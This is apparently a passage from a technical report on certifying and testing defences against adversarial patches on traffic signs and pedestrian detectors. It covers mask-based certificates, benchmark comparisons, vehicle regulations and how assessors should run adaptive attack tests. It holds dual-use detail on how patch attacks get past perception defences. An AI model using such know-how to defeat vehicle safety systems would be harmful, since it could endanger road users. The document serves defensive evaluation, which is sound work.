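An attacker puts a patch on pixels 3 and 4 of the certified image. Only mask B hides the whole patch, so the attacker may be able to choose the answers under the other three masks.

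| First mask | Answer | Answers after adding A, B, C, D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no entry | no entry, stop, no entry, no entry | rejected |
| B | stop | stop, stop, stop, stop | returned |
| C | yield | no check, most common answer | |
| D | yield | no check, most common answer | |

The attacker cannot avoid this outcome by choosing other answers. The single-mask answers can never all agree on a wrong label, because B gives "stop". A wrong label from A cannot pass the second check, because adding B hides the patch and brings back "stop". If a wrong label is the most common one, B's answer differs from it and passes its own check, because B hides the patch whichever second mask is added, and the ten runs have already shown that the answer is then "stop".

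The proof holds for an attacker who knows the classifier and the masks completely. It also does not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result.

### Certified accuracy on photographs and road signs

The table gives results on ImageNet for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured its own method and PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported the last row.

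| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% |

The network used for PatchCleanser scored 84.8% without a defence, so the protection costs about one point of clean accuracy.

CertMask's 75.5% needs more caution than the other figures. CertMask uses one round of masks and guarantees that a fixed number of them, say two, hide the patch. If the answers disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly twice or, if there is none, the most common label. The paper's theorems concern how the masks cover the patch and do not settle whether this vote is safe. Suppose there are ten masks, the two that hide the patch give the right label, and the attacker controls the answers under the other eight. If one of those eight gives the right label and seven give the same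 wrong one, the right label appears three times, no label appears exactly twice, and the wrong one wins. Unless the certification procedure rules this out, 75.5% is not a proven lower bound.

Road signs are harder to certify than photographs because a small symbol in the middle often decides the class. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 pictures of German signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. A small network with ordinary training misclassified about 3% of pictures when a mask covered the edge and 50% to 59% when it covered the centre. None of the 651 speed limit pictures received a certificate. The researchers then trained the networks on signs hidden by random pairs of the defence's masks, most often near the centre. The table shows the results for a larger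 network.

| Training | Clean accuracy with the defence | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| With masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

Training on the masks does not weaken the certificates as evidence in the way that training on a test's own corruptions weakens a corruption score. The masks are part of the defence, and each certificate still depends on 666 checks of the individual test picture.

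The attack in the last column was designed against the classifier without its defence and then transferred to the defended one, so 85.7% is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The true figure lies between 60.0% and 85.7%, which leaves about a quarter of the pictures undecided.

### Certificates for inputs that already carry a patch

These certificates start from a clean picture with a known label, and a car has neither. Zhou and colleagues proved that masking methods such as PatchCleanser cannot certify a picture whose patch already fools the classifier. When a mask hides the patch, the classifier returns to its original answer, which disagrees with its answer on the unmasked picture, so the check fails. PatchCleanser may still return the right label, but the car has no confirmation that the label is right.

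MRCert can issue such certificates by combining up to four masks. With a 32-pixel patch, only 15.6% of ImageNet pictures are guaranteed a certificate for every patched version. MRCert also certifies fewer clean pictures than PatchCURE.

A weaker kind of certificate guarantees only that the system will raise an alarm. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal tested Minority Reports, an earlier method of this kind, and certified 74.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. They object that an attacker can then trigger the alarm at will, which is a serious problem for a car without a driver. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends alarm certificates to images that the classifier gets wrong even without a patch.

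### Certificates for object detectors

A driving scene contains many objects, so a single label is not enough. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that assign several labels to an image, but these labels do not give the objects' positions. For detectors, the 2025 comparison by Zheng and colleagues included two certified defences against attacks that hide objects, DetectorGuard (2021) and ObjectSeeker (2022).

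DetectorGuard uses a certified image classifier to check the detector's output and raises an alarm if it suspects an attack. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) instead draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it blacks out one side and then the other, and runs an ordinary detector on each of the 120 resulting images. If a line misses the patch, one of its two images contains no pixels the attacker controls. If the patch is to the left of a car, blacking out everything to the left of a line between them hides the patch and leaves the whole car visible. If the patch is on the car, any image that hides the patch also hides at least part of the car.

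The detector now reports the same car many times, so ObjectSeeker removes duplicates. It drops a box found in a half picture if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box from the full picture. The attacker may have influenced the full picture, so the proof has to allow for the worst replacement. If $b$ is the box from the half picture and $o$ the real object, the surviving box covers more than this share of the object:

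$$\frac{0.6\,|b|-|b\setminus o|}{|o|}$$

Here $|b\setminus o|$ is the area of $b$ outside the object. If the object has area 200 and a box of area 100 lies entirely inside it, the share is 30%. If 70 of the box's 100 units of area lie outside the object, the result is negative and there is no guarantee.

The next table shows certified recall, the share of all labelled objects that have a certificate, on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC. The patch covers 1% of the picture, and the detector is set to find 80% of the objects without a patch.

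| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 31.2% | 68.0% |
| Close to the object | 23.0% | 55.2% |
| On the object | 10.4% | 22.5% |

ObjectSeeker lowered average precision on clean images only from 93.9 to 92.6. On COCO, which has more kinds of object, the same detector was certified for 11.7% of objects when the patch was on the object.

The certificates in the table require a box to overlap only some part of the object, however small, so a box around a pedestrian's foot would count. Only ObjectSeeker's certificates also guarantee the right class. When the researchers required more overlap, certified recall for patches on the object fell sharply.

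### A higher score or a guarantee

Zheng and colleagues tested the certified defences alongside nine defences without proofs, using T-SEA patches against YOLOv3. The table gives the average precision (AP) for detecting people.

| Defence | Certificate | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 32.20 | 29.83 |
| DetectorGuard | yes | 68.50 | 68.32 |
| ObjectSeeker | yes | 69.16 | 68.91 |
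| PAD | no | 86.57 | 80.24 |
| NutNet | no | 87.42 | 84.04 |

PAD and NutNet lead by about 18 points with one patch. All the figures, including those of the certified defences, are scores measured under one attack, and the comparison does not report how many people had a certificate. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a box that covers a third of a person can satisfy ObjectSeeker's certificate, but AP counts it as a missed person and a false detection.

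Suppose 100 pedestrians carry patches. One defence finds 87 of them and has no certificates, while another finds 69 and has certificates for 20. Against a better attack, the number found could fall as low as 0 for the first defence, but no lower than 20 for the second. The measured score is the better guide if attackers reuse published patches. Against an attacker who studies the finished system, only the 20 certified detections are certain, although the certified defence may well find more than 20.

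PAD kept most of its protection under an adaptive attack, but this may be because the attack was hard to optimise. A certificate's guarantee doesn't depend on how well an attack is optimised, at least for the objects it covers.

### Size, number and computing time

Every certificate depends on the patch size assumed in advance. In the nine-pixel example, no mask fully covers a patch on pixels 2 to 4, so the proof no longer applies. Assuming a larger patch is safer but leaves fewer images with a certificate. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 by 112, a quarter of the image.

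The 2.4% used for the German signs is small, equivalent to a sticker about 9 cm square on a 60 cm wide sign that fills the picture. Hingun and colleagues tested street signs with patches 25 cm square, which would cover about 17% of the same picture.

The shape and number of patches also affect how many pictures can be certified. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, PatchCleanser certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the picture, but only 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. It certified 45.8% against two square patches of 1% each and 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. Two patches are even harder for a detector, since a picture of 600 by 1,000 pixels has more than $10^{11}$ pairs of positions. The ObjectSeeker paper reports certified recall of 5.1% for two small patches on the object, but its tests covered only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs, so that figure is an estimate,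 not a proof.

A camera that records 20 pictures per second leaves 50 milliseconds to process each one. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per picture with 36 masks. With fewer, larger masks it took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy dropped from 62.2% to 44.3%. ObjectSeeker can reach 40 milliseconds with eight graphics processors and other optimisations. Both papers suggest protecting only some of the pictures in a video, which would leave the others open to attack.

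### Attacks that the proofs leave out

The proofs for patches assume that every pixel outside the patch stays exactly the same, so they don't cover fog, small changes to the whole image, or a patch so bright that the camera adjusts its exposure. ObjectSeeker's certificates cover attacks that hide objects but not attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there, although a false sign may be the easier attack on a car that remembers signs. None of these certificates covers attacks that add false LiDAR points.

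## What an assessor should require before a pass counts

Certificates cover only some attacks, so an assessor still depends on attack tests for the rest. Existing rules do not specify how hard the testers must try. Most of the conditions for a convincing test come from research on defences that passed weak tests and later failed.

### What the present rules ask about attacks

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to get approval for vehicle cyber security in countries that apply it. They must assess a long list of threats and "any other relevant risk", and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of their protections. The regulation does not mention adversarial inputs or attacks tailored to a system. The closest threats on its list are interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for which it gives the example of a magnet near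 a gearbox sensor.

The regulation pairs these threats with controls on remote and unauthorised access, which do nothing against a sticker on a stop sign. But manufacturers must find another protection where the listed one is insufficient, so an approval authority could already ask for evidence about patches. The current text has been in force since January 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the UN group in charge reported in September 2026 on vehicles built in several stages, the roles of approval authorities, approvals for components, and software identification, none of which concerns perception.

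The British Vehicle Certification Agency's page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, updated in May 2026, maps the regulation closely to ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 industry standard for vehicle cyber security engineering. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues found no AI-specific guidance in either the regulation or the standard.

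ISO (2024) describes the subject of ISO/PAS 8800, its document on AI and safety in road vehicles, as unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient AI output, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Neither this description nor the titles of the first 14 clauses, listed in ISO's preview, mention attacks. ISO published the document in December 2024 and has already marked it for revision.

ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft on statistical methods for neural networks, includes a short passage on attacks. ISO (2025) proposes counting the inputs that a network gets wrong when standard attacks, such as PGD and the one-step fast gradient sign method, change them by up to a fixed amount. Testers set a threshold in advance, and a network that stays within it counts as robust. The draft does not ask testers to adapt the attack to a defence. ISO closed the vote on the draft in April 2026, and its catalogue lists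 it as still under development.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from a European standards body, catalogues general-purpose attacks on AI components. It notes that tests of how components work together are also needed, but does not cover them. It describes a database of stored adversarial examples as justifiable because attacks often transfer between models. Such a database can expose weaknesses, but transfer rates vary so much that a pass is weak evidence of robustness.

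The German requirements come closest to an attack test for vehicles. Alagarswamy and colleagues, from the federal security agency BSI, the supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT, compiled 50 of them. Under Requirement 7, a system must stay within an allowed worst-case error. The team counts adversarial attacks among the possible worst cases, but the auditor chooses the case and the limit. In a trial audit, the team required a traffic sign classifier to be right more than 90% of the time. It scored about 79% on 2,580 pictures with simulated heavy rain and about 21% under a PGD attack, so it failed both tests. An auditor who chose lighter rain might have passed it without running an attack. The team adds that attacks in the physical environment are the larger threat and more important to test.

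The requirements are still proposals. In its summary *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), BSI noted that standards for AI-specific risks were missing. According to the trade site B2B Cyber Security, a follow-up project, which BSI (2023) presented as an example of its work on mobility, is meant to produce concrete test criteria. The consultancy usd reported in *A5* (2026) that BSI published a draft framework for auditing AI systems of all kinds in July 2026, with comments open until the end of August.

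### A written threat model and a frozen system

The threat model for a vehicle should state the attacker's goal, the sensors they can affect, the maximum size and number of patches, the distances and speeds, and which output counts as a failure. Carlini and colleagues also ask developers to justify the limits they place on the attacker. Attackers got past the LiDAR defences CARLO and SVF with fake cars that the developers' threat model did not cover. An assessor who had read that threat model beforehand could have asked why it ended at 8 metres.

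Developers have to write the threat model before the test. If 20 cm wide patches don't fool the system but 30 cm wide patches do, a developer who sets the size limit after testing can choose 20 cm and report a perfect result.

The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, but Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by using the system. New random choices that the software makes for each image meet both conditions, but the design of a patch filter meets neither, because a new design takes months of work and anyone can rent the car and test how it responds.

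The test has to cover the whole defended system, including the filter, the detector, the tracker and any alarm, because several defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had passed only because their developers had attacked just part of each one. The developers also have to freeze the system before the attack begins. Otherwise, if they repair a weakness after each successful attack, the final version has never faced an attack designed for it.

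Adapting a network to run on a car's computer also changes the network. ISO's draft warns that a change in numerical precision can affect robustness and calls for a new assessment. Lower precision adds rounding steps that have no useful gradient, so an attack run directly on the rounded network may do worse even though the network is no harder to fool. The tester should therefore also optimise the attack on the full-precision version, then test it on the version in the car.

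If the system can reject an input or hand control to the driver, the assessor needs to know how often it does this when there is no attack. The defence Shadow-Catcher, for example, rejected most real objects in a later test. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the share of attacks caught against the share of ordinary inputs wrongly rejected, for every alarm threshold.

### Attackers who know the defence and did not build it

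When an attack fails because the tester made a mistake, it looks the same as a successful defence. Carlini and colleagues consider this one reason people in security fool themselves so easily. They advise developers to stop defending their system once it is finished and try as hard as possible to break it. That is difficult for anyone who wants the product to succeed, so an assessor should bring in a team with no stake in the product.

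The team needs the code, the trained weights and a simple script that runs the complete defence on one input. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences from the 2018 conference as testing them. At that ratio, an assessor who pays for 30 days of testing without providing the code may get about five days of attacks.

Before starting, the attackers should write down why the defence might stop ordinary attacks and what kind of attack could get around it. For a defence that compares two camera models, the obvious attack is a printed sign that both models miss. For a filter that looks for busy patterns, the obvious attack is a patch with a smooth pattern. If the final report contains no such attack, the assessor should ask why.

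A test in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence adds very little evidence of robustness. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study to show that some defences failed even against it. According to the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and Wagner regret not making this purpose clear, because others cited the study to justify testing only against uninformed attackers.

### Checks on the attack itself

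An assessor also needs evidence that the attack could have found a weakness if one existed. The table adapts checks from Carlini and colleagues' guidelines to a test of patches meant to hide pedestrians.

| Check | Expected result if the attack works |
|---|---|
| Double the number of search steps | The success rate hardly changes |
| Allow a larger patch | The success rate rises |
| Allow a patch that covers the whole picture | Every attack succeeds |
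| Remove the defence | The attack succeeds easily |
| Try at least 10,000 random patterns per picture | Fewer successes than with the optimised patch |
| Use an attack that sees only the system's final answer | Fewer successes than with full knowledge |
| Attack a copy with a deliberately planted weakness | The attack finds the weakness |

A patch that covers the whole picture can show an empty road, leaving no pedestrian for a detector to find. If the attack search can't find a successful patch of that size, the search is faulty. Several of these checks correspond to the five warning signs of hidden gradients.

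The German trial audit shows why such checks are useful. The undefended sign classifier was still right about 21% of the time under a PGD attack with a limit of 0.3. Random guessing among the 43 types of sign would be right about 2% of the time. Alagarswamy and colleagues do not specify the scale of the limit. If it refers to colour values from 0 to 1, it is almost ten times the usual limit, and a working attack should have left almost no correct answers. The classifier failed the audit anyway, but it would have passed if the pass mark had been 20%.

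Planted weaknesses also help the assessor judge how much a pass should raise confidence in the system, which depends on how likely the test was to expose a real weakness. If the team finds nine out of ten planted weaknesses, the assessor can roughly estimate that likelihood at 90%. This estimate is probably too high, because planted weaknesses are likely to be easier to find than unknown ones.

Carlini and colleagues warn against ticking off their list mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences do not. For example, the noise defence that Popovic and colleagues examined showed none of the five warning signs, and only averaged attacks exposed its weakness.

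### Results for each input, and a record of failures

A report should give the result of every attack on every input, because the assessor needs these results to calculate the worst case for each input.

Results for each image show whether a strong attack has missed something. Suppose an attack that uses the gradient succeeds on 60 of 100 images, and one that uses only the system's answers succeeds on 40. The averages look right, because the attack with more information did better. But if 15 of the 40 are images on which the gradient attack failed, the two together succeed on 75, so the gradient attack missed some weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such images when a gradient attack works properly.

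The attackers should also record what did not work, stating the idea, settings, computing time, working days and best result for each attempt. An outside expert can then see whether the team gave up on a promising idea too early. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner broke one detection method only after changing their attack's objective. If they had given up after the first attempt, a good record would have let someone else spot the problem.

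PARAPET, the testing tool by Molina-Markham and colleagues, produces part of such a record automatically. If it finds no way past a protection, it returns the disturbances it tried, their simulated results, and an estimate of how many attempts an attacker would need with a similar search. Molina-Markham and colleagues left measuring how much of the search space the tool had covered to future work. Without that measurement, 250 failed attempts could all have been in the same small part of the space.

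### Secret tests and repeats after updates

ETSI advises testers to make sure that a system is not designed to recognise the test's adversarial examples and behave differently when it sees them. In 2015, regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with emissions tests. Developers can produce a similar effect unintentionally by training a filter on the patches that the assessor later uses.

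Some scenes, patches and attack methods should stay secret to guard against developers training on them. Detailed results help developers prepare for the next test, so the assessor should return only overall results at first and replace the secret tests regularly. This conflicts with the advice of Carlini and colleagues to publish code and models so that others can check an evaluation, but the assessor can resolve most of the conflict by publishing tests once they are no longer in use. A secret suite is still a fixed suite, so it cannot replace attacks built for the system.

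Retraining the detector or changing the filter means the attackers need to run a new search, because adversarial patches made for the old version are no longer a fair test. They can save time by starting from patches that worked before. Updates that don't affect perception, such as a change to the car's radio, don't require a new search.

Regulation 155 already provides a basis for repeat tests. Manufacturers must notify the authority of any change that affects a vehicle's cyber security, and the authority can then demand new tests. They must also confirm at least once a year that their protections still work, so a newly published attack method could prompt a new test even if the software hasn't changed. In May 2026, a UN working group received a proposal to add software identification numbers to the approval forms under this and other regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These numbers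 would make it easier to check whether the software on the road is the version that the attackers tested.

### A report of 95% on the patch suite

Suppose a supplier reports that its pedestrian detector, which includes a filter against patches, scores 95% on the patch suite. The system found the pedestrian in 1,900 of the suite's 2,000 images, which were made by inserting each of 40 patches into each of 50 photographs.

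The supplier had trained the filter on 30 of the 40 patches. On the other ten, the system detected the pedestrian in 440 of 500 images, or 88%. The most effective of these ten hid the pedestrian in 15 of the 50 photographs. In 20 photographs, at least one of the ten hid the pedestrian. The supplier had started with 60 photographs and dropped ten in which the system missed the pedestrian even without a patch.

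| What the figure counts | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All images in the suite | 1,900 of 2,000 | 95% |
| Only patches that the filter had not seen in training | 440 of 500 | 88% |
| The most effective of these patches, used in every photograph | 35 of 50 | 70% |
| The most effective of these patches for each photograph | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| The same, including the dropped photographs | 30 of 60 | 50% |

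The right figure depends on the threat model. The system was right in 35 of 60 photographs (58%) if the attacker must print one patch and use it everywhere, and in 50% if the attacker can choose a patch for each scene.

The sample is also effectively much smaller than 2,000, because the images show only 60 different scenes. If the supplier drew the scenes at random from the relevant traffic, the true share for these ten patches would probably lie between 37% and 63%. If it picked them from a public photo collection, nobody can say how the result relates to traffic.

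The patches came from research on three other detectors and were not designed to get past the filter. An attacker who studies the complete system could do better, so 50% is an upper bound on its worst-case performance on these 60 photographs. The supplier added the patches with software and did not test printed ones or measure whether a car would brake. It has since retrained the detector.

The evidence shows that, in half of 60 photographs, an older version of the system found the pedestrian with each of ten digital patches made for other detectors. If the system scored only 30% on the same 500 images with the filter switched off, the filter clearly helps against copied patches. But the evidence does not show that the system is 95% robust to patches.

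### Cost, skill and the question of when to stop

Adaptive tests cost more than running a stored suite. To say with 95% confidence that a particular attack fails in at least 95% of scenes, an assessor needs to see it fail in all 59 of 59 randomly drawn scenes, by the same calculation as for 300 random draws. Against a defence as slow as PAD, one search of 1,000 steps takes more than eight hours, so 59 scenes take about 20 days on one machine, though twenty machines could finish in about a day. The attackers' working time probably costs more than the computing, particularly if they have to develop a new method.

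The cost of an adaptive test is easier to justify for some functions than for others. In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues remark that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. This weakens the case for an expensive test of a function that only displays traffic signs to the driver. The remark is less persuasive for emergency braking, where one successful patch could work on every car of the same model and injure someone. Carlini and colleagues also point out that a determined search can expose rare failures that random tests would miss, so the test has some value even if nobody ever attacks the car.

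Adaptive tests are also harder to repeat than fixed ones, since two teams will try different attacks. A successful attack is easy to repeat, because the team can save the patch and anyone with the same version of the system can check that it works. Only a failed search is difficult to reproduce, which is another reason to require a record with code and settings. A stored suite gives the same score every time, but it doesn't test how the system copes with new attacks.

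The results also depend on the attackers' skill. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a new attack on defences that others have already broken, which gives the assessor a way to check the team as well. Another option is to hire two teams that do not communicate. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, of which 8 are the same. The second team has found 8 of the first team's 12, or two thirds. If it also found about two thirds of all the weaknesses, there are about

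$$\frac{12\times 10}{8}=15$$

in total. The teams have found 14 different ones, so perhaps one is left. If they had only 2 in common, the same calculation would give 60 weaknesses, of which they had found 20. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the teams work independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will have read the same papers and will tend to find the same easy weaknesses, so the estimate is probably too low.

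The hardest objection to answer is that a search for attacks has no natural end. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to assume an attacker who will spend as much time as necessary, and no real test can meet that standard. Molina-Markham and colleagues offer a more practical standard, which relates confidence in a protection to how hard it is to find a way past it.

An assessor can fix the effort in advance, for example 40 working days with full access to the code. The attackers continue until they have used this time, tried every attack on their initial list and found that more search steps no longer improve their attacks. If they find a new type of weakness near the end, the assessor should extend the test. This rule also protects the manufacturer from an assessor who demands one more attack after every pass. Passing does not prove that no attack exists, so the approval should state how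 much effort the attackers spent.

### Fixed suites as a first gate

Running a fixed suite first saves money. If a manufacturer is considering 20 defences and 12 fail against stored patches, the attackers have to study only the other eight. Carlini and colleagues consider withstanding attacks that ignore the defence necessary but not sufficient, so a first gate should check for it.

Failing the fixed suite is reliable evidence against the robustness claim, provided that the stored attacks fall within the threat model. A defence against patches of up to 20 cm should not fail because the suite contains patches of 50 cm. The pass mark also has to match the claim. If the manufacturer claims only that the system withstands 80% of attacks, a score of 85% is no reason to reject it.

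Scores on stored patches should not decide which defences go on to adaptive testing. In the 2025 comparison by Zheng and colleagues, NutNet scored slightly higher than PAD on stored patches and was much faster, but PAD held up better when the attacks targeted the defences. A manufacturer with money for only one adaptive test could easily have picked NutNet. It would be better to run adaptive attacks on several different kinds of defence, even if some have lower scores.

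The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 counts a system that meets its threshold as robust. An assessor could instead use the same measurement to decide whether the system may proceed to the adaptive test, and the threshold would work well for that purpose.

### Rating the effort an attacker needs

Security laboratories test products that nobody can prove safe against every attack. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products such as smart cards, they rate an attack by the time it takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. They score each factor, and the total determines the rating. The certification then covers attackers up to a certain level. ISO/SAE 21434 has manufacturers rate how feasible attacks are, and one of its suggested methods uses the same five factors.

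An assessor should require a test whose length matches the threat model. If the threat model includes two experts with full knowledge of the system and three months to attack it, a week of testing by one student is not enough. Test length also helps an assessor compare two protections that both survived. If the teams were equally capable, a system that resisted experts for two months has stronger evidence behind it than one that resisted them for two days.

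Some known attacks would get low ratings. Wang and colleagues found their two working patches with published methods and about two hours of testing per car, although rebuilding those methods took expertise. The protection that Molina-Markham and colleagues tested would get a higher rating, but only provisionally, because their search left out the obvious attack on both detectors.

Finding a printed patch that defeats a particular car may take an expert team months, but after they publish it, anyone with a printer can use it. Molina-Markham and colleagues make a similar point about test statistics, noting that a disturbance is no longer a rare case once attackers have discovered it. The assessor should therefore rate the effort of copying an attack separately from the effort of finding it, and ask how quickly the manufacturer could update all its cars after a patch became public.

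Ratings also go out of date. When someone releases a tool that automates an attack, the attack can suddenly require less expertise and time, even though the car has not changed. The yearly confirmation under Regulation 155 would be a good time to rate the known attacks again.
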